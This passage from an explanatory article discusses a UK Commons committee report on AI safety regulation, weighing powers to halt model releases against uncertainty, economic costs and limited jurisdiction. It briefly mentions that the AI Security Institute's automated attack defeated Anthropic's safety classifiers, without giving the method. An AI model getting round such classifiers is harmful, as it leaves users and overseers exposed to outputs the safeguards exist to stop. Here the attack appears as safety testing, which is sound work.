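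The committee also has a practical argument. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in the world, but it is not a regulator. It cannot require a company to show it a model before release, report incidents, or act when the two disagree about safety. When its automated attack defeated Anthropic's classifiers, for example, it could not order Anthropic to fix them.

The report lists ten gaps in Britain's rules and makes recommendations for each. Among other gaps, the rules contain no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers. Its inquiry began in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave, as the committee recounts in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry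 into AI security risks* (2026).

There are good arguments against such powers. Governments know little about AI, and it changes so quickly that an early law may lock in measures that do not work, though *Trust but Verify* adds that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Risk estimates are also too uncertain for companies to give numbers, and a public limit on risk would face the same problem.

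Officials can also stop the wrong model, as the US government may have done with Fable 5 in June. If a regulator stopped ten models for three weeks each and only one was dangerous, users of the other nine would lose 27 weeks of access in total. That could be a reasonable loss if it prevented a catastrophe, but a large one if it prevented only a minor cyberattack.

Politicians object to regulation most often on the grounds of economic competition. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker said that the United States fears falling behind China, while Britain fears losing growth and points to Europe as a warning. The speaker rejected the idea that regulation and growth are opposed. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, so badly designed rules that prevented a tenth of that would cost up to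 £3.8 billion a year. But the committee also argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

Britain also has limited power over the companies concerned. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, outside its jurisdiction. It could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but not from training it or using it internally. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

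These objections are stronger against a numerical limit than against a power to stop a release. A regulator can find a serious gap in a company's safety argument without an exact estimate of risk. METR found such a gap in May 2026 by reviewing a single section of a report. A regulator with the same access could require the company to fill the gap before release. The regulator could also publish its reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

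The power would be most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The committee treats irreversible releases as a separate gap for this reason. However, British law could do little about weights that a foreign company publishes abroad.
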